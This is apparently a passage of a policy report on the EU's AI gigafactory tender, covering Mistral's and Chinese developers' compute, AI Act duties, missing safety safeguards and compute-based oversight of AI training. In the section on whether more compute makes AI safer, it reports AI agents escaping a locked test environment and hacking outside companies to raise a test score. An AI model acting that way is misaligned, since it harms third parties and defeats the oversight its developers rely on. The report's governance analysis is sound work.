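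Mistral's funding round would pay for 21 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at €2 an hour, so the company can afford a run on the scale of most 2026 Claude models without any help from the EU. But the same money would cover Anthropic's computing bill for only about a month. Mistral has to make it last much longer and spend it on data centres, salaries and expansion abroad as well as training.

Mistral is also building its own supply of computing. If the 13,800 GPUs it financed in March are GB300s, they would exceed the opening minimum for a large gigafactory by more than half. It plans much more in the longer term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that five large companies and institutions have bought multi-year units of this future capacity. They are the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini,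 the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French public investor. The planned gigawatt is slightly more than the combined minimum of 930 MW for all seven gigafactories when finished.

These sales are useful evidence about European demand, because customers committed money before construction, as the gigafactories' operators hope theirs will. They also mean the gigafactories have probably lost Mistral, the European developer most able to fill one, and gained a competitor for customers. Mistral may still rent some computing time from them, particularly if its own construction runs late, but it has little reason to base its main training programme on a machine that another company runs and shares with other customers.

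Mistral has an American anchor customer too. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European GPU capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The income makes it easier for Mistral to build, but it can't train on chips it has leased to Microsoft. La Clé Publique also points out that the critical chip supplier remains American. Mistral, a private company, has thus reached nearly the same arrangement as the tender allows, with American chips, a European operator and a hyperscaler as an early tenant.

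It is less clear whether Mistral is trying to build the most capable model in the world. In its funding announcement, it describes the contest over "who could build the most powerful model" as the concern of an earlier period. It now stresses control, offering models that customers can download, adapt and run on their own premises, and it lists more than 125 large companies as customers. This business is sensible for a company with a fraction of its competitors' computing, and it can finance steady research. But customers who buy control and reliability will often accept a model some way behind the best, so Mistral is under less pressure to reach the frontier.

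Mistral's record supports the demand sceptics on one point, since the company needed customers and investors before it could use chips on this scale, and it got the chips once it had both. But its record also counts against their more pessimistic claim that Europe lacks the capital for such a company. Nobody has yet shown that a European developer can keep raising money at the rate that frontier development requires.

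### The Chinese developers

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have stayed within months of the best American models with far less computing power. The strongest of them are arguably frontier developers, so their success is the best argument that Europe could produce one with clusters of the size EuroHPC is planning.

They have also done it with worse access to hardware, because US export controls limit which chips they can buy. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. European developers can buy Nvidia's latest systems freely.

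The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. In its projection for Horinger, Epoch counts 76,000 of Huawei's next-generation chips as about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about half an H100 each. If Meituan's chips were similar, its cluster had about 25,000 H100-equivalents, the initial size of a medium gigafactory.

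So a medium site could be large enough for a strong model. But the Chinese developers had advantages that the tender does not supply. Meituan and Alibaba can fund AI research from their very large businesses and use the results directly in their own apps. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of GPUs and employed the engineers to use them. Competition between many companies in one large market also gives researchers experience and other places to work.

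Staying close behind is also easier than leading. A follower knows which approaches work and can study published research and open models. Some followers also use distillation, which means training partly on the answers of stronger models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this with its models in early 2025, and American developers' terms of use forbid it when the aim is to build a competitor. European companies would face greater legal risks if they tried it, because they do business in the United States. But they can start from Chinese models that anyone may download, and a company that adapts one well could offer a competitive model at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. It would then depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best work.

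The gigafactories could help a European follower more than a European leader. A start-up that received 2,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would have 4.3 million hours, worth €8.6 million at €2 an hour. That is about one and a half times what DeepSeek used for the final run of V3. The 120 million hours for development at a large site would cover 27 such projects in five years. None would produce a frontier model on its own, since V3 was already two years old by the end of 2026. But a team that got impressive results from its allocation would find it easier to attract investors, much as Mistral did with its early models.

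### The clause on undivided blocks of chips

Governments buy computing hours that are spread over five years, which is a problem for a large training run. At a large site in its first phase, these hours average out to 4,600 H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 634 days on that capacity, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

EuroHPC JU wants to solve this with its best-efforts clause, under which the operator gives such jobs priority on a single block of chips. If a developer got all 40,000 H100-equivalents at a newly opened large site, the run would take 72 days and use 35% of the public hours for the five years. With half of those chips, it would take about five months.

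The clause gives a developer no right to such a block, however. The public buyers have to request it, so a start-up or a university would have to persuade EuroHPC or a national authority to ask. The operator has to provide the block only "to the extent possible", and the details require its agreement. An operator that has leased half its chips to a cloud company for five years can truthfully reply that it has no undivided block of 40,000 to offer. EuroHPC would have trouble proving that the operator had not tried hard enough.

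Operators also have commercial reasons to be reluctant. Clearing half the site for five months would mean moving or turning away customers who pay by the hour and might not come back. The public buyers pay a price fixed in the bid for the hours they use, and the clause provides no extra payment for the disruption. Small customers also don't need the fast network that connects tens of thousands of chips for a single job, though the scoring includes speed tests for training, which gives bidders some reason to build one.

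A developer's best chance would be in the first months after a site opens or expands, when many chips have no customers yet. The operator would welcome the income, and a large run would test the machine thoroughly, but the hardware would also be at its least reliable. EuroHPC could improve the odds by agreeing with the winners, before they sign other leases, on a fixed period of several months in which a named project may use a specified number of chips. This would replace a best-efforts promise with a reservation that the operator could budget for.

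Projects with sites in several countries are less suitable for a large training run, because EuroHPC divides its purchases among the sites and a developer would have to split the run between separate machines. Researchers have trained models across distant data centres, but usually less efficiently than in one place.

### EU money for training models

Besides providing access to chips, the EU can support a developer by paying for the model itself, including the people who build it. It has done this on a small scale. In 2024 the Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge gave four companies a total of €1 million and 8 million hours on two EuroHPC supercomputers. Those hours were about a ninth of the number in a 10^26 run, and they were on chips slower than the H100. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres that began work in 2025, is developing open models for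 European languages with a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the Digital Europe Programme. Its entire budget, spent on computing at €2 an hour, would buy about a quarter of a 10^26 run.

These projects have purposes other than matching the best American models. Good open models for Estonian or Maltese are valuable even if they are far from the frontier, and commercial developers have little reason to make them. But the grants for these projects are typical of what the EU has given for large-model training, and such grants would have to grow at least tenfold to support a serious attempt at the frontier.

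EuroHPC could concentrate resources on one or two teams through the competition for open frontier models that Regulation 2026/150 allows. However, the winners would receive only computing time, and their models would have to be open. That requirement suits some developers better than others, because a company that gives away its best model has to earn its money from services around it, as Mistral largely does.

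The EU's most direct support for a would-be frontier developer has come from outside the gigafactory plan. The Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed fund managed by the firm EQT, co-led Mistral's €3 billion funding round. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also invested, according to Mistral. A developer can spend equity investment on whatever it lacks, such as chips, researchers or a sales team, and private investors help judge whether it deserves the money. Equity is riskier for taxpayers than computing time, which another user can take over if a project fails.

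EuroHPC could still use the tender to back a single developer. If it gave one project all the EU's development time at the three large gigafactories in the first phase, the project would receive 180 million hours at €2 an hour, worth €360 million in total. That would be enough for 2.6 runs of 10^26 FLOP over five years, if the project could gather the hours into undivided blocks. It would need several times that amount from other sources for experiments, salaries and serving its users. Universities, start-ups and small firms would lose their free development time at Europe's three largest sites.

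## What the plan requires on safety

A company that trained a frontier model at a gigafactory would have safety duties under EU law, but almost none would come from the gigafactory plan. EuroHPC wrote detailed rules on cyberattacks, data protection and foreign interference, while relying on the AI Act to address the dangers of the models themselves, such as help with building a biological weapon or a loss of human control. The Act places duties on the model's developer, not on the owner of the computers.

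### Safety in the plan's main texts

The plan's architects treated safety as a matter for the AI Act from the start. When von der Leyen launched InvestAI in Paris, she said that AI had to be safe and that this was the Act's purpose. Two months later, the Commission promised in its Action Plan to set up a service desk to help companies comply with the Act. The Council of the EU also began the preamble to its gigafactory regulation with the Act, and credited the Union with "setting guardrails" for AI. The article on foreign consortium members, which EuroHPC JU quotes in its answers for member states, covers harm to the Union's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security".

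EuroHPC JU's tender specifications contain the conditions that a consortium has to meet, so they are the most useful place to count mentions of safety. The word "safety" appears four times in the main text, excluding the annexed forms and the guidance on ownership. Two of these mentions concern fire protection and the physical security of the building. The other two describe tools that the operator offers to users of its AI services.

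The AI Act comes up 13 times:

- nine times next to data protection law;
- twice in lists of cybersecurity rules;
- twice in connection with auditing tools for customers.

None of the 13 passages refers to a particular duty under the Act. Frontier models appear once, as something the site's software should be able to support. The terms "systemic risk" and "model weights" do not appear. The Act uses the first for the dangers of the most capable models, and the second means the trained parameters that a thief would want to copy.

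A safety requirement could still appear under different wording, most likely in the evaluation criterion called "quality of service, including security/cybersecurity and trustworthiness". EuroHPC JU lists 12 elements for evaluators to assess under this criterion. Three are about service to users, and the other nine are listed below by main subject.

| Main subject | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
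| Cybersecurity and site security | 6 | Certified security management, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, isolated zones for sensitive work |
| Data protection | 1 | Encryption, backups and protection from foreign laws |
| Legal compliance | 1 | The AI Act and two EU cybersecurity laws |
| Screening of users | 1 | Approval of sensitive agreements with foreign customers |
| Risks from highly capable models | 0 | None |

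Some elements fit more than one row. For example, the one on security management also mentions compliance with EU law. But none of them could reasonably go in the last row.

EuroHPC JU writes that a gigafactory must be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI", but to ensure this it asks bidders only to follow the sovereignty rules on data, jurisdiction and outside interference. A site could follow all of these rules while a customer trained a very dangerous model there.

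### The weight of trustworthiness in the scoring

The criterion covers trustworthiness, user support and cybersecurity. It is worth 15 of the 100 points for technical quality, or 6% of the quality score and 3% of the final score. EuroHPC JU does not set weights for the criterion's 12 elements. If they counted equally, the one that names the AI Act would be worth 0.25% of the final score.

A bid needs at least 9 of the 15 points to stay in the competition. A consortium with full marks therefore leads one that barely passes by 6 points, or 1.2 points in the final score. It would lose that advantage by charging about 5% more than the cheapest bidder.

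Every consortium must still comply with the AI Act, just as it must comply with labour law. But the low weight gives bidders little reason to compete on safety or to offer more than the law requires.

### Guardrails for ready-made services

Bidders can also earn points for safety in Layer 3 of the public services, the ready-made AI tools for public administrations and small firms. Service quality in this layer is worth 25 points, or 6.25% of the final score. EuroHPC JU lists eight things for evaluators to consider, including "advanced AI guardrails", "safety compliance tools" and auditing mechanisms that fit the AI Act. If all eight had equal weight, these three would make up about 2.3% of the final score, nearly as much as the whole criterion on service, security and trustworthiness.

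Guardrails are filters around a finished model. A guardrail might block a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, or stop a city's chatbot from revealing personal data. They are useful where the operator runs the model and controls how people access it.

The guardrails don't cover a model that a customer trains on rented chips. That customer works in layer 2 or directly on the machine, decides which safety tests to run and can take the finished model elsewhere. A large cloud company that rents part of the site also chooses the guardrails for its own services. Even in layer 3, EuroHPC JU sets no minimum standard for guardrails, so evaluators have to judge each bidder's description of them.

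### Screening users

User screening covers more of the site than any other safeguard in the tender, because it extends to the final users of capacity that a cloud company resells. EuroHPC JU does not define "final user". The term presumably covers a company that rents chips through a cloud provider, but it would be impractical to screen everyone who chats with a model running on those chips.

The rules became somewhat more open before the tender began. In June 2026 EuroHPC JU told prospective bidders that both bidders and users had to come from "like-minded" countries. The July specifications describe a gigafactory as open to users worldwide, subject to screening. A Chinese developer, which could not have rented any chips under the June version, could now apply, but any agreement that might raise concerns about the EU's interests or security would need the Public Governance Body's approval.

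The screening is seriously limited as a safety measure because it mainly checks who the user is. Suppose a well-known French company and a front for a sanctioned government both want to train a model that is good at finding software flaws. Screening should stop the front, but the French company would probably pass. The operator would have no duty to ask what the company's model could do, how the company planned to test it or who would get access.

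Each operator also designs its own procedure. EuroHPC JU does not list forbidden uses or set a level of computing above which a customer must explain its project. The Public Governance Body's power of approval covers foreign customers but not European ones, even if their projects are dangerous.

Even so, the screening could support stronger rules later. An operator that has checked its customers' identities and measures their use for billing already has much of the information a regulator would want about a large training run.

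### Sensitive work and the chips themselves

EuroHPC JU asks for stronger security where customers simulate critical infrastructure or do dual-use work, which has both civilian and military applications. The operator must then follow NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and protect the site physically. This requirement does not cover formally classified information.

These measures protect the work from spies and saboteurs but do not limit what a customer may build. A pharmaceutical company training a model to design proteins could get an isolated section of the machine with its own encryption keys, but nobody at the site would have to check whether the model could also design toxins. The AI Act also leaves a gap, because it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

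Under the preliminary contract terms from June, an operator may use its chips only for its own gigafactory and cannot transfer them without EuroHPC's agreement. If the chips come from the United States, the operator must also take measures to comply with American restrictions on their use, in line with the EU–US trade deal. These terms have some safety value because they make it harder to divert chips to a country under export controls. But the American restrictions concern where the hardware goes and who uses it, and the US government can change them for its own reasons.

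### Four safeguards that are missing

The tender specifications include none of four safeguards that would apply directly to training very capable models. The AI Act provides for three of them in some form, but makes developers responsible for them.

| Safeguard | In the tender specifications | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations before or during large training runs | No requirement | Developers must evaluate systemic-risk models |
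| Reporting of large training runs | No requirement | Developers must notify the Commission |
| Protection of model weights | General cybersecurity only | Developers must secure the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Computing time for safety research | No reserved share | No requirement |

Model weights are the least neglected of the four. EuroHPC JU wants customers to keep control of their "proprietary AI models", and good encryption, access controls and isolated zones would protect weights along with other data. But the weights of a frontier model are a far more attractive target than most business data. A foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal them, and EuroHPC JU does not specify what kind of attacker a site must resist.

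Safety researchers can apply for the EU's free computing time, but they have to compete for it with everyone else. At €2 an hour, the EU's €1 billion for the first phase buys 500 million H100-hours. Reserving 1% of those hours for safety research would provide 5 million, enough to run about 114 H100s for five years.

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform promises that AI developed in the gigafactories "will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics". Whether that promise holds for safety depends almost entirely on how well the AI Act works.

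### The developer's duties under the AI Act

The best defence of the tender is that safety rules should apply to AI models rather than to the data centres where they are trained. A developer could train one model in Spain, another in Texas and a third on its own computers, and the same European hospitals could use all three. Rules for seven gigafactories would not cover most of these models and could drive customers to other data centres. The developer also chooses the training data, runs the tests and decides on release, so it knows far more about the risks than the data centre's operator does.

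The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company or institute that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A gigafactory operator does not become the provider by renting out the chips. The basic duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. That is about 6.9 million H100-hours, which a newly opened large gigafactory could supply in about a week. A start-up using 2,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would reach about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

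Exceeding the number creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risks. The developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute if they pose such risks. This flexibility matters because better algorithms make models more capable at the same training compute.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. It must then:

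- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which people or other AI systems try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The last duty applies to the gigafactory indirectly. A developer that rents chips cannot guard the building, so it has to get suitable security promises from the operator.

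The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that follow it write a safety framework, run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, protect unreleased model weights and send the Commission a report on the model before release. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Companies that do not sign have to show by other means that they comply.

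Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce the model's risks. It can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than anything EuroHPC could realistically put in a contract for computing time.

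Customers who adapt someone else's model usually avoid the stricter duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is about 23 million H100-hours, or €46 million at €2 an hour. Removing the safety training from an open model can take a tiny fraction of that compute.

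### The disputed exemption for research

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Lawyers disagree about how much this exemption covers.

On a broad reading of the exemption, a developer has no duties under the Act while it trains and tests a model internally. This reading fits the plain wording and protects ordinary research from paperwork. But some of the most serious accidents could happen before release, for instance if someone stole the weights or an AI agent broke out of a test environment. On this reading, the Commission could do little under the Act until the developer offered the model to customers.

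On a narrower reading, a developer that intends to sell a model already has duties during training. The notification rule supports this reading because it applies as soon as a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, often before training starts. Requiring notification that early would make little sense if every other safety duty began only at release. The Commission's guidelines also treat the start of the main training run as the beginning of a model's life cycle.

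The narrower reading is more convincing for commercial models, but it does not help with models that their developers never intend to release. A separate exemption covers models developed and used solely for scientific research.

This matters for the gigafactories because EU-funded research is one of the main uses of their free computing time. A university consortium could train a model above 10^25 FLOP for its own experiments and have no systemic-risk duties, even though the public had paid for the run. If it published the weights for anyone to use, the duties would normally apply, and the Act does not exempt open models from the systemic-risk rules. The winners of EuroHPC's possible competition for open frontier models would therefore have to comply. They would need to finish their evaluations before publication, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

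### What remains uncovered at the site

An operator has its own duties under the AI Act if it does more than rent out computing power. If it builds a translation tool for public administrations, for example, it is the provider of that system. If it develops its own general-purpose model and offers it to customers, it has the same duties as any other developer. Cybersecurity law also applies to it as a data centre or cloud company. Under NIS2, it must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant security incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A major theft of model weights from its systems should qualify, although the report would go to national cybersecurity authorities, not the Commission's AI experts.

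For models that customers train, the operator has no duty to:

- ask whether a customer expects to pass 10^25 FLOP;
- check that the customer has notified the Commission;
- report a very large run itself;
- pause a run when there are signs of danger.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also target developers, so it cannot use them to order a gigafactory to stop a job. Staff at the computing site are the people most likely to notice if a developer hides a run or wrongly relies on the research exemption, but they have no duty to tell anyone.

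The United States set a precedent for placing duties on computing sites. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second. That speed takes roughly 100,000 H100s, about the final minimum size of a large gigafactory. Biden's administration also proposed that cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

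A European version could start from the operator's billing records. If operators reported any customer that used more than 3 million H100-hours on one project, they would catch most runs of 10^25 FLOP, even those that use faster 8-bit arithmetic. But a company that ran a chatbot on 350 H100s for a year would also exceed that threshold. Operators would have to tell training from everyday use, for example by looking at how many chips worked on one job and how much data they exchanged. A developer could avoid detection by splitting its run among several sites, unless the operators shared their records.

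EuroHPC and national governments could act sooner on the computing time they buy. They decide who gets it, and EuroHPC JU confirms that member states will "manage, allocate and use" their own shares. They could require any project seeking a large allocation, including research projects that the AI Act exempts, to have an evaluation plan and adequate protection for its model weights. This would need no change to the Act or the tender. If computing time costs €2 an hour, the requirement would cover about 11% of a large site's capacity in the first phase. Public buyers would need the operator's agreement or a new law to apply it to the rest.

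## Whether more publicly backed computing capacity makes AI safer

People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether governments should help build more computing capacity. Some regard public computing as a check on the few companies that now decide how AI develops. Others fear that it would give more organisations the means to build a dangerous model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating powerful AI nor spreading it is "automatically safe". Much of the risk depends on whether anyone can challenge the decisions of those who control the technology.

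### The case for spreading computing power

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). The paper sets out the arguments for a large European expansion without endorsing them. Supporters fear that one or two dominant organisations would be a "single point of failure", where a power struggle inside a company or an error that nobody outside could detect might have catastrophic results. They argue that with large computers in several democracies, more people could notice a dangerous development and respond. Advocates of public AI and of a CERN for AI add that a public developer would answer to voters rather than investors.

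Independent researchers need computing power too. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities without it can study small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their largest ones. For example, a method that detects deception in a small model may fail in a larger one, and researchers have to run the larger model to find out. CEPS (2025) suggests steering the gigafactories towards research on safety and reliability.

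Another proposal is a protected section of a data centre where auditors could examine a frontier model without being able to copy its weights. Developers often refuse such deep access because they fear leaks. The Future Society points out that existing hardware can prove, with about 1% more computing, that an output came from the model the developer claims to be testing.

Supporters also expect European regulators to gain influence. RAND, an American research organisation, advised the Commission to aim for "strategic indispensability", which means building infrastructure that others need and using it to negotiate access to computing and frontier models. Grimm argues in *Building liberal compute* that restricting Europe's access might become harder once several companies run AI infrastructure there. According to The Future Society, a US directive of 12 June 2026 ordered Anthropic to cut off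 non-American access to its two most capable models, days after their release. Such restrictions prevent European evaluators from testing the models.

### The case against

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a mathematical model of a race between AI projects in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, because a team that takes its time has more rivals who might finish first.

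*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies gradually absorb the other frontier projects, perhaps reducing the total from four to one. This is nearly the opposite of creating a new European competitor. The partnership's clear lead would reduce the pressure on it to cut corners. The paper acknowledges that the plan would concentrate power even further.

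Others worry about how many organisations can train a dangerous model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that the spread of frontier capabilities is alarming if a single misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction from AI for two decades, take this possibility seriously. Their report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours an international system that could halt dangerous development. One of its research questions is whether the US government can stop hostile foreign actors from getting enough computing power for dangerous models.

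More sites also mean more places where a model could be stolen or escape. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. If one of the best-funded developers can lose control of a test, a data centre operator opening its first large AI site should expect its customers to do so too.

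### Would the gigafactories spread dangerous capabilities?

The gigafactories could do this by helping to create a new frontier developer or by renting chips to customers who use them dangerously.

The plan alone is unlikely to produce a new frontier developer, which would also need money for researchers, experiments and running a business. The sites are also small. If all seven reached their final minimum size with Vera Rubin chips, they would together have about 720,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's measure, or 60% of the current capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone. That much capacity would give American developers little reason to cut corners, and would do little to break up the concentration of computing power that worries the other side.

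The risk from customers depends on what they want to do. Someone who wanted to strip the safeguards from an open model might rent 64 H100s for a month:

64 × 24 × 30 × €2 = about €92,000

Many cloud companies already offer that much computing capacity, so seven more sellers would hardly change who can get it. Screening customers might even make a gigafactory less attractive to criminals than an ordinary cloud service.

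Free computing time is different because it can make projects possible that could not happen otherwise. At €2 per H100-hour, the EU's share of the development time in the first phase comes to about 280 million hours, enough for 40 training runs of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The EU is unlikely to use all of it this way, but a university team could get enough to train a model with advanced biological or hacking skills. If the model remained a pure research project, the Act's safety duties might never apply. The public buyers choose these projects, so they can refuse them or set conditions.

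*Two AI Metrics Diverged* distinguishes two kinds of danger. Some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of skill, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. The computing needed to reach a fixed level keeps falling, so restricting it only buys time. Other dangers come from having a more capable model than everyone else, and those who can keep increasing their spending on computing can stay ahead. The first gigafactories will open in 2028 or 2029, when today's dangerous skills will take much less computing to reproduce anywhere, and they will be too small to put a customer ahead of the largest developers. The plan's direct contribution to both kinds of danger therefore looks small.

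The proliferation argument is stronger for larger proposals. Stanciuc reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of global AI computing by 2030. The Future Society puts that share at more than 50 gigawatts, over 50 times the combined minimum for the seven gigafactories. Whether such an expansion would speed up AI and its risks depends partly on whether companies would otherwise have built the same capacity elsewhere.

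Security is a more immediate concern. Suppose that thieves had a 2% chance each year of stealing a frontier model from any given site. If all seven sites held a copy, the chance of at least one theft would be:

1 − 0.98^7 = 13%

The real probabilities are unknown and would differ from site to site, but every additional copy adds to the risk. The Future Society notes that foreign companies, or the governments that license their exports, may refuse to keep frontier models in Europe if security is too weak. That could limit the risk by leaving poorly protected sites with few valuable models to lose, but those sites would also provide no leverage and nothing for auditors to examine.

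### Would buying computing time make developers accountable?

Public computing makes developers more accountable only if someone acting for the public can influence what they train, how they test it and whether they release it. A purchase contract provides this influence only for the hours the public buys, about 11% of a large site's capacity in the earlier example. If a commercial tenant uses the other 89% to train a reckless model, the governments paying for the site have no more say over it than over a model trained in the United States.

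*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that public computing programmes in the United States and Europe are still far from letting users govern them. Even full public ownership would not guarantee safety. A state laboratory could conceal its failures on grounds of national security, and politicians might push it to release a model before an election. Unlike the gigafactories, the proposed CERN for AI would at least have one institution that decides what to train and has to explain its decisions to the member countries.

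Safety research is the most realistic of the promised benefits, because it only requires setting aside computing time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, already has priority access to publicly funded computers. When the United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, the first call for projects also focused on safe and trustworthy AI.

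But this research does not require a gigafactory. The Future Society estimates that a protected section for audits would need only tens to low hundreds of GPUs. A section with 100 H100s would use less than 1% of the EU's computing time in the first phase, and the AI factories could provide that today. Auditors are more likely to lack permission to examine the models than to lack the chips to run them.

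The leverage argument is weaker still at the planned scale. An American developer that disliked European rules could do without seven medium-sized sites, especially if it only rented part of one. The EU's influence comes mainly from its market, which these companies want to keep. Hosting could help more narrowly by giving future laws a firmer legal basis for regulating training itself, not only the sale of finished models. That would matter most for models that developers train in Europe but never offer to customers.

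### A regulator with a stake in the industry

The Commission promotes the gigafactories, sits on EuroHPC's board and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Virkkunen is responsible for both the computing programme and the Act. If the largest customer of a struggling gigafactory trained a model that failed its safety evaluation, the Commission could deprive the site of its main source of income by restricting the model, and so damage a project it had defended for years.

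The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Congress doubted that one body could do both, so in 1974 it divided the tasks between two agencies.

Under the purchase model, the EU will own no shares in a gigafactory and receive none of the profit, so its financial interest in the sites is small and its interest is mostly political. It has a more direct financial interest in Mistral through the Scaleup Europe Fund, which means the Commission now supervises a developer whose value affects the return on European public money.

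National governments are even closer to the industry. France's public investment bank owns part of Mistral, and France has pledged €100 million for a gigafactory. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, described it as an obvious attempt by a leader to hold back everyone behind it, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026). Lescure might have said the same if France had no stake in an Anthropic competitor, but the public cannot easily tell, which is the usual reason for keeping regulators and investors apart.

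The conflict could also make the Commission too strict with American developers, punishing them for faults that it tolerated in a European one. An independent evaluator with the right to publish its findings would help in both cases. A rule barring officials who work on the gigafactories from decisions about models trained there would also help.

### Safety conditions on public money

Some people take a middle position, accepting that Europe will build more computing capacity and asking what the public should demand in return. They draw on research into regulating AI through computing providers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that most AI development uses rented chips, and that a few cloud companies own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. A regulator can therefore learn a lot about AI development from a small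 number of firms.

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) borrowed its main idea from banking. Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and the scheme would give computing providers similar duties for very large AI jobs. Heim and colleagues developed this in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives providers four roles:

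- securing models and the infrastructure they run on;
- keeping records of large-scale use;
- verifying that what customers do matches what they report;
- enforcing the rules, if necessary by withdrawing access.

Heim and colleagues argue that computing providers can probably use data they already collect to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. They also want providers to report in a standard form, so that a regulator could add up the computing used in a training run that a developer had split among several providers.

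Governments have since made more progress on checking customers' identities than on overseeing their training runs. President Biden's reporting order lasted only until January 2025. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made operators of large computing clusters check customers planning very large runs. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of American chips, to stop users who are barred from buying the chips from renting them instead. EuroHPC's user screening also focuses on who the customer is.

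Public buyers could go further in their own contracts and allocation rules.

| Condition | What public buyers could require | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Proof of who is behind a project and who will receive the model | A reputable customer can still build a dangerous model |
| Reporting of large runs | Notice before a project passes a set number of chip-hours | Better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous model needs |
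| Security standards | Protection against state-backed theft for the most capable models | High cost, so probably practical at only one or two sites |
| Reserved capacity | A fixed share for safety research and audits | Researchers also need access to developers' models |

The Future Society has made the most detailed security proposal. Ordinary commercial and research work would be protected at level 2 or 3 on RAND's five-level scale. At least one gigafactory would handle only the most sensitive work, at level 4 or 5, which should withstand attacks by the most capable intelligence services. Special hardware there would produce cryptographic evidence of which software was running and whether anyone had altered it. The Centre for Future Generations similarly wants certain critical uses of AI to run only in designated high-security public data centres. Keeping frontier models at one such site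 would also reduce the number of places from which they could be stolen.

Advocates of reporting recognised early that it works only if computing use is a good proxy for risk, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. Public buyers could partly avoid this problem by also asking what a model is for, and scrutinising a small project on virus design more closely than a large one on translation.

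Conditions are easiest to enforce on free computing time, because a university that rejects them would have to pay for chips elsewhere. Commercial customers could switch to another provider, so rules for them would have to cover every large data centre in the EU, including those that developers own. Egan and Heim suggested including companies that train on their own chips. A rule limited to gigafactories would miss Mistral, the European developer most likely to train a frontier model, because it is building its own data centres.

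### The 2026 calls to slow down

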